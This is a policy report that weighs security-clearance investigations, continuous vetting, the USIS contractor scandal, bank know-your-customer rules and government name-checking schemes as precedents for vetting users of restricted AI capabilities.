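There were 4,249,053 cleared people in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. No recent official count is directly comparable. The nearest current figure, from DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), is the roughly 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in the 2025 fiscal year, some of whom are in positions of public trust and have no clearance. In the same year, DCSA completed more than 2.6 million investigations of all kinds and about 722,800 adjudications.

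### What an investigation misses

Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Investigators could not have found a plan to spy when the agency hired him, because he didn't have one yet. Vetting failed differently with Ana Montes, who had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, also in 1985, and still got her clearance.

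*Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, about three a year. Among those who began spying between 1990 and 2007, 37% had no clearance; the other 63% had passed an investigation at some point. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 cases in which people took Defense Department information or other resources without permission, and found no demographic profile that would identify such people in advance.

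These studies start with people who were caught, so they can't show how many would-be spies the process turns away or deters. That number could be large. But the studies do show that many people who passed later betrayed secrets, and a longer investigation at entry would help only with those who already had something to find.

More checking at entry is also limited by how rarely applicants go on to betray secrets. If one in 10,000 did, and an investigation flagged 80% of them and 1% of everyone else, more than 99% of the people flagged would never betray secrets.

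Investigators get better evidence from a person's conduct after entry. In the critical pathway model, which researchers use to study insiders, a person's predispositions combine with later stresses such as a divorce or a debt. The person then starts behaving in worrying ways, and the organisation fails to respond. An investigator can look for the predispositions before entry, but most of the rest hasn't happened yet.

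Some of the warning signs are violations of need-to-know, such as looking at information that the job doesn't require (DCSA, 2021). Jack Teixeira, a cleared member of the Air National Guard, did this in 2022 and 2023 while posting secrets online. His superiors saw him taking notes on intelligence and reading material unrelated to his work. They admonished him twice but let him keep his access, and the leaks went on until shortly before his arrest in April 2023. Watching his conduct could have stopped the leaks sooner if his superiors had removed his access.

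An AI company can act on such signs faster than those superiors did, so extra money for vetting would usually do more good if spent on staff to follow up suspicious use than on longer interviews with applicants. But an attacker who needs only one session will have what he came for before anyone reads the log, so the entry check still matters a great deal for the most dangerous capabilities.

### Continuous vetting

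Until recently, the government reinvestigated Top Secret clearance holders every five years and Secret holders every ten. Aaron Alexis got a Secret clearance in 2008 through the Navy Reserve. Police arrested him that year for disorderly conduct and again in 2010, after he fired a gun through a neighbour's floor. In August 2013 he told police that he was hearing voices. A month later, with his next routine review still years away, he used his contractor's pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he killed 12 people.

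In 2018 the council began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces these periodic reviews with continuous vetting. ODNI (2020), the office of the Director of National Intelligence, names seven kinds of record that the automated checks cover:

- clearance eligibility
- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit reports
- commercial public records

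An FBI service called Rap Back keeps a person's fingerprints and reports any change in their criminal record as it happens. DCSA has begun extending the service to contractors.

When a check produces an alert, DCSA decides whether it is valid and worth pursuing, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. Investigators and adjudicators then gather the facts and decide what to do about the clearance. DCSA received one early alert, about an employee with an arrest warrant for attempted murder, five and a half years before the employee's next review was due, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021).

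The service costs agencies between $83 and $95 a year per person, less than 2% of the price of a Top Secret investigation. The database searches are cheap, but people have to review the alerts they produce. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of 2025. In one quarter of 2026, open investigations arising from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000, which is one reason the backlog is growing again. At the 2025 rate, 50,000 AI users would generate roughly 1,200 alerts a quarter.

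The new computer system for security clearance vetting is years behind schedule. The Defense Department started building the National Background Investigation Services in 2016, after hackers stole clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management, and planned to finish in 2019. It now aims to finish by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Czyz puts spending on the new system and the old ones it should replace at $2.4 billion up to 2024, with another $2.2 billion expected by 2031. GAO considers the latest cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. Agencies still use older systems, and a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

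DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, although the council still rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor". About half of the agencies in GAO's survey nevertheless said the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when taking on staff, compared with an estimated 22% of contractors.

Continuous vetting would have flagged Alexis's arrests, but it probably would not have flagged Teixeira for reading files he shouldn't have, because that doesn't create a criminal or credit record.

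### USIS: when a contractor did the investigating

The government contracts out some of this work. In 1996 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, turned its investigations branch into a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS). By 2014 contractors performed 70% of background investigations, and USIS did almost half of those. It had also done the investigation of Alexis. *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, gives the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on internal documents and the Justice Department's complaint. The Republican staff's own report concentrated on OPM's weak supervision.

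USIS's main contract required it to investigate each applicant and then have one of its own reviewers check the file for gaps before sending it to OPM. OPM paid 90% of the price when the file arrived and 10% when it closed the case. Each review took time and therefore delayed most of USIS's payment.

The Justice Department alleged that from March 2008 to September 2012 USIS sent at least 665,000 files, about 40% of its cases, without the full review. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing". According to the complaint, the chief executive set revenue goals, and the finance chief worked out how many cases USIS had to review or dump to reach them.

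In April 2011, OPM noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in one week, an average of 3,278 each. USIS blamed a gap in OPM's computer systems. Under a second contract, USIS staff also helped OPM process and close finished cases, which gave the company an advantage in avoiding detection. The Justice Department alleged that USIS employees worked out which types of case federal staff were likely to examine and avoided dumping those.

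Meanwhile, OPM was rewarding the company for its performance. The Washington Times (2014) reported $11.7 million in awards for 2008 to 2010. The Democratic staff's total of $16 million also includes $4.3 million for 2011. At least 75% of senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue. The chief executive received more than $1 million in bonuses and stock.

The case came to light through Blake Percival, a USIS director who said that the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to dump files. He sued on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department joined the suit in October 2013 (*US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services*). OPM let the contracts lapse in September 2014, and USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. They settled that August by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM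 owed them. The Justice Department noted that the claims were only allegations and that no one had determined liability.

The allegation about the 665,000 investigations mainly concerned missing reviews, not fake investigations. OPM later examined 1,100 of the dumped files, from a group that USIS had also closed under its second contract, and judged 90.7% complete or adequately explained. In *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* (2015), McFarland, OPM's inspector general, reported rechecking 120 of those files and rejecting 21 that OPM had accepted, most of them for missing information that nobody had explained. That 18% rejection rate doesn't apply to all dumped files, because McFarland's office chose ten of the 120 from among the problem cases.

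The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018) looked at 76 files on tax agency staff. Documents supporting the work were missing from 75 of them, though OPM's rules hadn't always required investigators to keep them. OPM conceded that two files fell short of its standards. A search of public records generally found nothing damaging that USIS had missed. However, prosecutors brought cases against more than 20 former investigators, some of them from USIS, for reporting interviews or record searches they had never done.

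The known damage to the quality of investigations was smaller than the headline number suggests, but the government could no longer tell which files were bad. A 2014 audit found poor controls at all three main contractors, not just at USIS, and one reviewer had completed 15,152 reviews in a month, according to Government Executive's *Contractors Are Still Taking Short Cuts on Background Checks, Audit Finds* (2014).

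Investigations done in-house by the government can also be poor. In 1999 GAO sampled 530 Defense Department investigations, and the vast majority failed federal standards. Pressure to clear a backlog can produce bad files in both public offices and private companies. USIS also had a payment scheme that rewarded it for skipping its own checks, and a second contract that let it help close the cases it had sent in.

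An AI company or government that hires an outside firm to vet users could easily repeat this failure if it pays per completed file. It would do better to hold back a large part of the fee until an independent reviewer has rechecked a random sample. The recheck should include phoning the people the firm says it interviewed, since a reviewer who reads only the file can't spot an invented interview. The client also needs a second vetting firm. When OPM dropped USIS, it lost its largest source of investigations, which probably contributed to the backlog of 2018.

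### Could the system take AI applicants?

If 50,000 people applied for restricted AI capabilities in a year, their cases would equal about 2% of the investigations DCSA completed in 2025 and 7% of its adjudications, which looks manageable from the number alone. The investigations would cost about $23 million at the Secret level and about $295 million at the Top Secret level, where the amount of fieldwork would be far harder to absorb. If the applications arrived together, they would increase the backlog of 121,000 cases by about 41%. The council already called the latest quarter's rise of 20,000 concerning.

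The wait is a bigger problem than the cost. A contractor's employee now waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, which is longer than American models' estimated lead over Chinese ones. A defender who applied on the day a model came out might therefore not get access until after attackers had something similar. Preliminary decisions would shorten the wait to a few weeks, but they rely mostly on the kind of record check that a much cheaper service could provide.

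Many applicants would also have no sponsor. The clearance system exists for government work, and a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in commercial software has no agency or classified contract to support her application. Congress would probably have to create a new legal basis for investigating people like her.

Existing clearances are easier to use. A cleared employee who changes jobs within the Defense Department now waits about two days for the new office to accept the earlier vetting. If an AI company could confirm a clearance as quickly, staff at defence contractors could skip part of the company's check, but not the purpose review.

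A new deep investigation makes sense where one person could do great and lasting harm, few people need access, and those people can wait. Anthropic's highest cyber tier is a good candidate. It caps each organisation at 25 users by default, so 100 organisations would have at most 2,500 users. Investigating all of them at the Top Secret level would cost about $15 million and add about 2% to the backlog.

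The case for deep investigation is at least as strong for employees of AI companies and cloud providers who could copy a restricted model or switch off its safeguards, because nobody can recall a stolen model. In biology, the closest equivalent is the small group of researchers who would use the riskiest design tools. Feldman and colleagues suggested that the federal government vet these researchers after their university has done so.

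## Making companies do the checking: evidence from banking

Officials do most of the checking for gun sales and security clearances, but in banking, private firms do it. A bank must identify its customers, watch their accounts and report suspicious behaviour, and the government punishes banks that do this badly. The US began building this system with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, now sets international standards for it.

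### What a bank has to do

Suppose a furniture importer opens a business account at an American bank. Under the customer identification rules, the bank collects her name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. Because the account is for a company, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. The usual threshold for ownership is a 25% stake.

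The bank then *assesses the risk* she poses by asking what her firm does, where its money comes from and how much it expects to move. An importer who pays one factory by bank transfer is a lower risk than a firm that takes in large amounts of cash. Riskier customers should get more questions and more frequent reviews.

For *sanctions screening*, the bank compares her name, and the names of people she pays, with government lists. Many matches are false because two people share a name, and staff have to clear them. If a match is real, the bank has almost no discretion. It must stop the payment, and the government can fine it even for an honest mistake.

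*Transaction monitoring* continues as long as the account is open. Software raises an alert when activity fits a known pattern or departs from the customer's profile. If the importer suddenly receives $400,000 from a mining company, an analyst looks at the payment and may ask her for an invoice.

If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank files a *suspicious activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days. The bank needs grounds for suspicion but no proof of a crime, and it can keep the account open. Investigators can then find the report by searching FinCEN's database. The government can also ask banks to search their own files for a named suspect.

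Customers might sue a bank for disclosing information about them, so FATF's standards call for legal protection for firms and staff who report in good faith. American law gives banks broad immunity from civil suits over their reports, though courts have disagreed about whether the immunity covers reports made in bad faith. The bank must not tell the customer about a report, because a launderer who knew about it could move the money.

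Banks can tell customers more than many banks assume. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises a joint statement from US regulators in September. Under the statement, a bank may not reveal that a report exists, but it may discuss the underlying facts, ask about the purpose of a payment, or explain that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud. An AI company under a similar ban could still tell a user which request prompted the concern.

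### Who checks the banks

Government examiners visit banks, read their procedures and test samples of accounts and alerts. If they find serious failures, the regulator can fine the bank and order it to fix them.

In December 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered Bank of America to repair its programme. In October 2026 it fined the bank $750 million. Newsroom America's *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) lists what the examiners found. The bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that it wasn't passing suspicious activity to its investigators, and its own auditors had missed long-standing problems. It had completed few of the significant steps it needed to take after the 2024 order.

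FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty at the same time but credited $750 million of it to the OCC's fine, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The U.S. Treasury puts the total, including a sanctions settlement, at more than $1.21 billion. The bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the law and had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to Newsroom America's *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026).

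The federal personnel office relied on USIS to clear a backlog, and paid the company awards while it was skipping reviews. Bank regulators don't depend on banks in this way. But the fine came almost two years after the order, and years after the bank learned of the problem. Restricted models have only a short lead, so an AI regulator would have to act much faster.

Regulators also rely on banks to be honest about their own records. In July 2026 New York's regulator penalised Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from an investigation. Morrison Foerster stresses that the penalty was for lack of candour, not for the underlying conduct. An AI regulator would need a similar power to penalise companies for withholding information, since most of the evidence about a company's vetting would be in its own logs.

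### Global Shell Games: testing whether firms ask

A fine shows that one firm failed, but it is little evidence of how often firms in general do the checks. To measure this directly, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, posed as customers and approached firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company, which has no real business of its own, can hide the owner of a bank account or a mansion, so the FATF standards require that the authorities be able to find out who controls it. In practice, that depends on whether the firm that set it up asked for identification.

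The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Other firms, chosen at random, got an email that differed in one respect. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and worked on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, he mentioned the FATF rules or penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

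A reply counted as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 22% of replies, the firm asked for no identification, and in about another 26% it asked for something weaker than a certified copy. One firm told a consultant with the terrorism profile that it could form his company anonymously "for an extra $25".

Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer with no ID required (1 divided by the share of approaches that produced such an offer). The average was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No approach to a firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas led to such an offer. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied required no ID, and only 10 firms out of 1,722 asked for certified documents.

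Supervision probably explains much of the difference. Many countries, including the US, did not license or regulate these firms at the time, while several countries that did had near-perfect records. So the American result mainly shows what happens when a government signs up to a standard but doesn't impose it on firms or check that they comply.

Obvious risk made surprisingly little difference to what firms asked for. In the international sample, firms were less likely to answer the riskier customers, but among those that answered, 34% asked the baseline customer for certified ID, compared with 33% for the corruption profile and 37% for the terrorism profile. The terrorism profile did reduce offers without ID, from 8.7% of all approaches to 5.4%.

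Mentioning the FATF's rules or penalties had no significant effect on offers of anonymous companies. But when emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, the rate of such offers fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms apparently pay more attention to an enforcer they already know. Offering extra money lowered the share of firms asking for certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%, but didn't significantly raise the share asking for no ID.

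About half of the international approaches and three-quarters of the American ones got no reply. Suspicion of the customer explains little of this silence. The researchers sent a harmless question, whether the firm was still in business, to those that had never answered, and more than 90% ignored that too. One limit of the study is that the researchers stopped at offers and didn't buy any companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later.

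A repeat of the study in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches led to an offer with no ID, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals also rose, and the two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real. During that decade, several governments had created public registers of company owners without requiring proof of what owners declared. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI company has a similar problem if it accepts an organisation's word that it checks its staff.

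Banks have faced these duties for longer, but an experiment suggests that they do no better. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes how the researchers formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, if they distinguished at all. They were also insensitive to how much money was on offer, which suggests that staff were following routines rather than weighing risk against profit. FATF's executive secretary complained in 2019 that banks' risk-based checks too often become "a tick-box process".

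### Do the reports help to catch criminals?

American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Most lead to no visible action. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports in 2017. A median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement, among banks that tracked this. If that rate held for all 19, the banks reviewed about 625 alerts for each follow-up.

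But investigators can read a report in the database without ever contacting the bank, so the number of follow-ups understates how much they use the reports. In a survey published in 2020, GAO estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That shows investigators find the reports worth searching, but not how many cases would have failed without them.

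Reports can also become useful when combined. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports on investment scams run from overseas, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster. A single bank would have seen only a few of the victims. Combining reports might help AI companies in the same way if an attacker splits a project between several models.

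The best-known criticism of the system is that criminals keep nearly all their money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of criminal proceeds in the financial system. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put the policy's impact on criminal finances at under 0.1%, and estimated that compliance costs firms more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

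Defenders reply that recovered money is the wrong measure. It leaves out crimes that people didn't attempt because moving the proceeds was too hard, and convictions that relied on bank records years later. The small percentages are also very rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. These objections to Pol's figures are fair, but defenders have no good estimate of deterrence, and after several decades of growing compliance costs they should have more evidence than they do. A similar system for AI would be easier to evaluate if companies and the government recorded from the start which reports stopped an attack, led to an arrest or turned out to be wrong.

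### Why banks report too much and drop whole groups

A bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal, but it usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Let *p* be the chance that an unreported transaction later costs the bank a fine *F*, and let *c* be the cost of filing a report. A bank that only wants to save money files whenever *pF* is greater than *c*. If a report costs $200 and the fine would be $2 million, it files whenever the chance of a fine is above 1 in 10,000.

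Each of these reports may make sense for the bank, but together they make the useful ones harder to find. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) uses an economic model to show that higher fines can therefore leave the authorities with less information.

A bank can also avoid the risk by closing accounts. Suppose a money-transfer shop brings in $10,000 a year in fees but costs $15,000 a year to monitor. The bank loses money on the shop even if it is honest. If most such shops look alike to the bank, it may drop them all, a practice the industry calls de-risking. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Charities that work in war zones have had similar trouble, and the people they help often have the fewest other ways to receive money.

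AI companies have the same incentives. An approved user who attacks a hospital could damage the company's reputation and bring government action, while refusing a freelancer costs it one small subscription. The risk may justify both companies' rules against giving individuals their more permissive tiers, but one would also expect such rules from a company that loses little by refusing an honest person.

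### Reforms in the US and Europe

American regulators now want banks to spend less effort on minor risks. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The main bank regulators have proposed matching rules. These were all still proposals in late October, and FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, according to Paul, Weiss. If FinCEN's rule works as intended, banks should have less reason to file reports just to protect themselves. But it would not penalise them for filing needless reports or closing accounts, so their incentives would still mostly favour doing both.

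The US has also loosened its rules on identifying company owners. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. In November it proposed that banks no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. The same proposal would specify what banks must collect about each owner, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says the changes relate partly to immigration status. Once companies are collecting identity data, a government can easily find new uses for it, and the same could happen with an AI scheme.

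FATF criticised the US on 1 December for gaps in corporate transparency, though it found the financial system otherwise mature and highly capable, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026). This matters for AI access because both Anthropic and OpenAI approve organisations, and a US business registration shows that a firm exists but often not who owns or controls it.

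The European Union is centralising supervision. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority opened in Frankfurt in 2025 and is due to start supervising about 40 of the riskiest cross-border financial firms directly in 2028. A single set of EU rules is due to replace national laws that differ in detail from July 2027. It is too early to know whether this will work better than the American approach.

### The attempt to bring KYC to AI computing

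*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government impose know-your-customer duties on companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced AI models. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips but could still use them through the cloud. Providers would check customers whose total computation passed a threshold, keep records, and report those that matched a high-risk profile to the Commerce Department. They already measure usage for billing, so they could do much of this without reading customers' data. They could also cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

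President Biden took up part of the idea in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting plan, under which cloud providers would identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The paper suggests extending the plan to domestic customers at the frontier. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer identification part also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so it kept some legal support after the revocation.

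Even a finished rule would have done little for user vetting, because it was about who trains a powerful model. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider also excludes services that sell access to a finished model. A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer used and whether it was for training, but unlike the company that runs the model, it doesn't normally see the prompts.

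### What an AI version would need

A law could require AI companies to identify users of restricted capabilities, assess their risk, monitor them and report suspicious ones. The main lesson from Global Shell Games is that somebody would have to test whether the companies comply. Testing should be easier than in banking, because only a handful of companies offer such capabilities.

The law would need to define suspicion more narrowly than "a request that looks like an attack", or companies would routinely report penetration testers. A better trigger would be activity that doesn't fit the user's approved purpose and that the user can't explain. If a firm approved to test its own software started probing a hospital, the company could pause the work, ask for evidence that the hospital agreed, and report the firm if it had none. Other triggers could include signs that someone has sold an account,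 or repeated attempts to get around safeguards after a warning.

The report would have to go to a *competent recipient*. FinCEN's staff can read financial records, but the recipient of an AI report would need to recognise whether an exploit works or a protein design is dangerous, and probably no single office can do both today. The recipient would also have to be available at short notice, since the 30 days banks have to file would be far too long for an attack already under way.

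Companies would need feedback on their reports to tell whether they are flagging dangerous users or just unusual ones. Without it, they will keep using the same poor criteria. The recipient could mark each report, or at least a random sample, as useful, not useful or still open, without giving details of the investigation. If marking individual reports would still reveal too much, it could send totals every few months instead.

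Finally, companies should face a *penalty for needless refusals*. Let *p* now be the chance that an applicant is harmful, *F* what the company expects to lose if it approves a harmful one, and *G* what it loses by refusing a harmless one. Refusing saves the company money when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, that is, when *p* is above *G* / (*F* + *G*). If *G* is zero, it saves money by refusing anyone who poses any risk. With *F* at $10 million and *G* at $100,000, it would refuse only applicants with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. Lawmakers could set *G* higher for basic defensive tools and very low for models that can attack power grids.

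That penalty is hard to enforce because a regulator usually can't prove that a refused applicant was harmless. But the regulator could pose as customers, as Findley and colleagues did, and submit the same mix of sound and faulty applications that would test a company's purpose review. A company that refused them all would fail as clearly as one that approved them all.

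## Passing an answer between a company and a government

An AI company may need a fact that only a government has, such as whether an applicant is on a terrorist watchlist, and a government may want to know who is using a dangerous model. The four main ways to pass such information between them differ in what each side learns.

| Arrangement | What the company learns | What the government learns | Existing example |
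|---|---|---|---|
| The company sends names and gets a yes or no | The answer | Who applied, and to which company | Pathogen laboratories, gun dealers |
| The applicant gets a government credential and shows it | That the government approved the holder | Who holds a credential, but not necessarily where they use it | Port workers |
| The government sends names to companies | Whom the government suspects | Which suspects are customers | Bank searches for named suspects |
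| Companies report suspicious users | Often nothing | Who the user is and what they did | Banks' suspicious activity reports |

### Sending names to the government

In the US, anyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, needs federal approval. The laboratory submits the person's name, and an FBI group searches electronic records for anything that legally bars them from access, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, then refuses access or grants it for up to three years.

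At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about 0.4% of that year's decisions. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had a disqualifying conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a mental-health ruling against them. None of the recorded reasons was a link to terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost. The check may still be useful despite the low refusal rate, because people who expect to fail may never apply and a laboratory is unlikely to nominate them.

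This arrangement makes it fairly clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Congress chose the grounds for refusal, the FBI is responsible for the search, and the laboratory is responsible for what its staff do with their access. An early evaluation by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the check provides a clear standard for access. Some scientists who want to use the riskiest biological design tools probably have this approval already, so an AI company could ask the programme to confirm it instead of starting a new check.

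Chemical plants also sent names to the government until the law behind the scheme expired. About 3,200 high-risk plants had to make sure that staff and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas had no terrorist ties. GAO's *Chemical Security* describes four ways to do it. A plant could submit names to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It could also rely on vetting by another DHS programme, scan a port worker's card, or look at a badge from a federal programme that vets its holders.

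CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or one in 38,000. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. Nobody knows what those 13 people would have done, so it is unclear whether the vetting was good value.

Congress let the scheme lapse in July 2023, and CISA closed the portal for submitting names. Guards could still look at old credentials, but CISA could no longer confirm that they were valid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, estimated that over the next four months plants decided on access for 36,000 employees without vetting. Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, thought the agency would probably have found a suspected terrorist in that time. Based on the scheme's past matches,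 the chance of finding at least one was about 43% using the rate per month and 61% using the rate per name, so the odds were closer to even.

Plants can't fill the gap themselves because they have no access to the watchlist. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary version of the scheme, but DHS rejected it. CISA officials worried about not being able to predict how many plants would join and about handling so much personal data. The worry about data has some basis, because DHS later had to investigate an intrusion into the portal where plants had submitted names, birth dates and other details, according to the consultancy ALL4. An AI company that relied on a similar service would need a plan for when it stops, and the government would need to delete the names it no longer uses.

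### Giving the company the whole record

The operator of a nuclear power plant takes a worker's fingerprints and sends them through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the FBI. The NRC then passes everything the FBI returns back to the operator, rather than just a yes or no. The NRC's *Licensee Criminal History Records Checks & Firearms Background Check Information* lists a price of $32 a person.

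The operator then decides whether to let the worker into protected areas unescorted. The federal rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR), gives only the operator this power. It requires the operator to check the worker's identity, past jobs, credit history and references, and to arrange a psychological assessment. After approval, colleagues must report worrying behaviour. At least every 31 days, a manager must also renew the list of people who still need to enter the most sensitive areas, much as under the need-to-know rule for secrets.

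An operator that reads the FBI's file is responsible for its own decision, but the law limits how it may use the file. Under eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, it can't refuse someone unescorted access solely because of a charge that a court dismissed, or an arrest more than a year old with no known outcome. Before a final refusal, it must show the worker the record and allow at least ten days to start a challenge.

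This arrangement suits an employer that will supervise someone in person for years. It is harder to justify giving an AI company the full criminal histories of thousands of strangers, most of whom want help with ordinary defensive work. A company could reasonably ask for more than a yes-or-no answer about those of its own engineers who can copy a restricted model.

### Letting the applicant carry the answer

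The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) vets port workers by taking their fingerprints and checking terrorism, immigration and criminal databases. Workers who pass receive a card, the Transportation Worker Identification Credential, which costs $124 and lasts five years. About 2.3 million people hold one, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The FBI's Rap Back service reports new criminal records while the approval lasts, according to TSA's *Information Collection Supporting Statement*.

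The port sees that TSA approved the worker, but not the file TSA used to decide. TSA doesn't need to know which gates the worker passes through, because the port can download the list of cancelled cards and check the worker's card against it locally.

At least a third of TSA's early letters of initial disqualification went to people it later cleared. When about 120,000 workers had enrolled, TSA had sent 2,033 of these letters, received 952 appeals and granted 705, according to MarineLink. Workers can appeal if the record is wrong or incomplete. If the record is right, they can request a waiver by showing evidence of rehabilitation. They have 60 days to do either, according to NELP (2015). At that early stage, TSA had granted only eight of 61 waiver requests.

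The card's main weakness is that a worker may still be able to use it after TSA cancels it. Only terminals for large passenger ships must use electronic readers that check the list of cancelled cards. Elsewhere, guards have to compare an eight-digit number with a spreadsheet to check a card, and many don't. GAO heard of a worker with a cancelled card who got in by using his father's. If a worker with a cancelled card does harm, both TSA and the port can deny responsibility, because TSA cancelled the card and no rule required the port to check it.

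Even the readers failed when TSA moved the list to a new server in July 2024. The change made the Coast Guard's own readers obsolete, and its inspectors were still checking cards by eye in May 2026. Officials at one port said they spent $500,000 replacing more than 100 readers. An AI company could avoid most of these problems by having software check for cancelled credentials at every login, if the government warns it before changing the system.

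### Sending suspects' names to companies

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the government can ask banks about people it already suspects of terrorism or money laundering, if the suspicion is reasonable and rests on credible evidence. An investigator sends the names to FinCEN, which passes them to banks across the country. Each bank searches its recent accounts and transactions, normally within two weeks, and replies only if it finds a match. Investigators then need a subpoena or similar order to get the bank's documents. A request doesn't oblige the bank to close the account.

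FinCEN had processed 9,091 requests by 23 June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). That averages fewer than 400 a year since the programme began in late 2002, though one request can name several people. Banks file millions of their own reports each year.

When a government gives banks the names of suspects to check against their customers, it is responsible for naming the wrong person, and a bank is responsible for overlooking a match. This method can't find anyone the government doesn't already suspect, and it lets thousands of bank employees learn whom the police are investigating. Far fewer people would see the names if governments shared them with AI companies, because only a few companies offer restricted models. But a company might protect itself by refusing every named applicant, which would punish innocent suspects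 and warn guilty ones.

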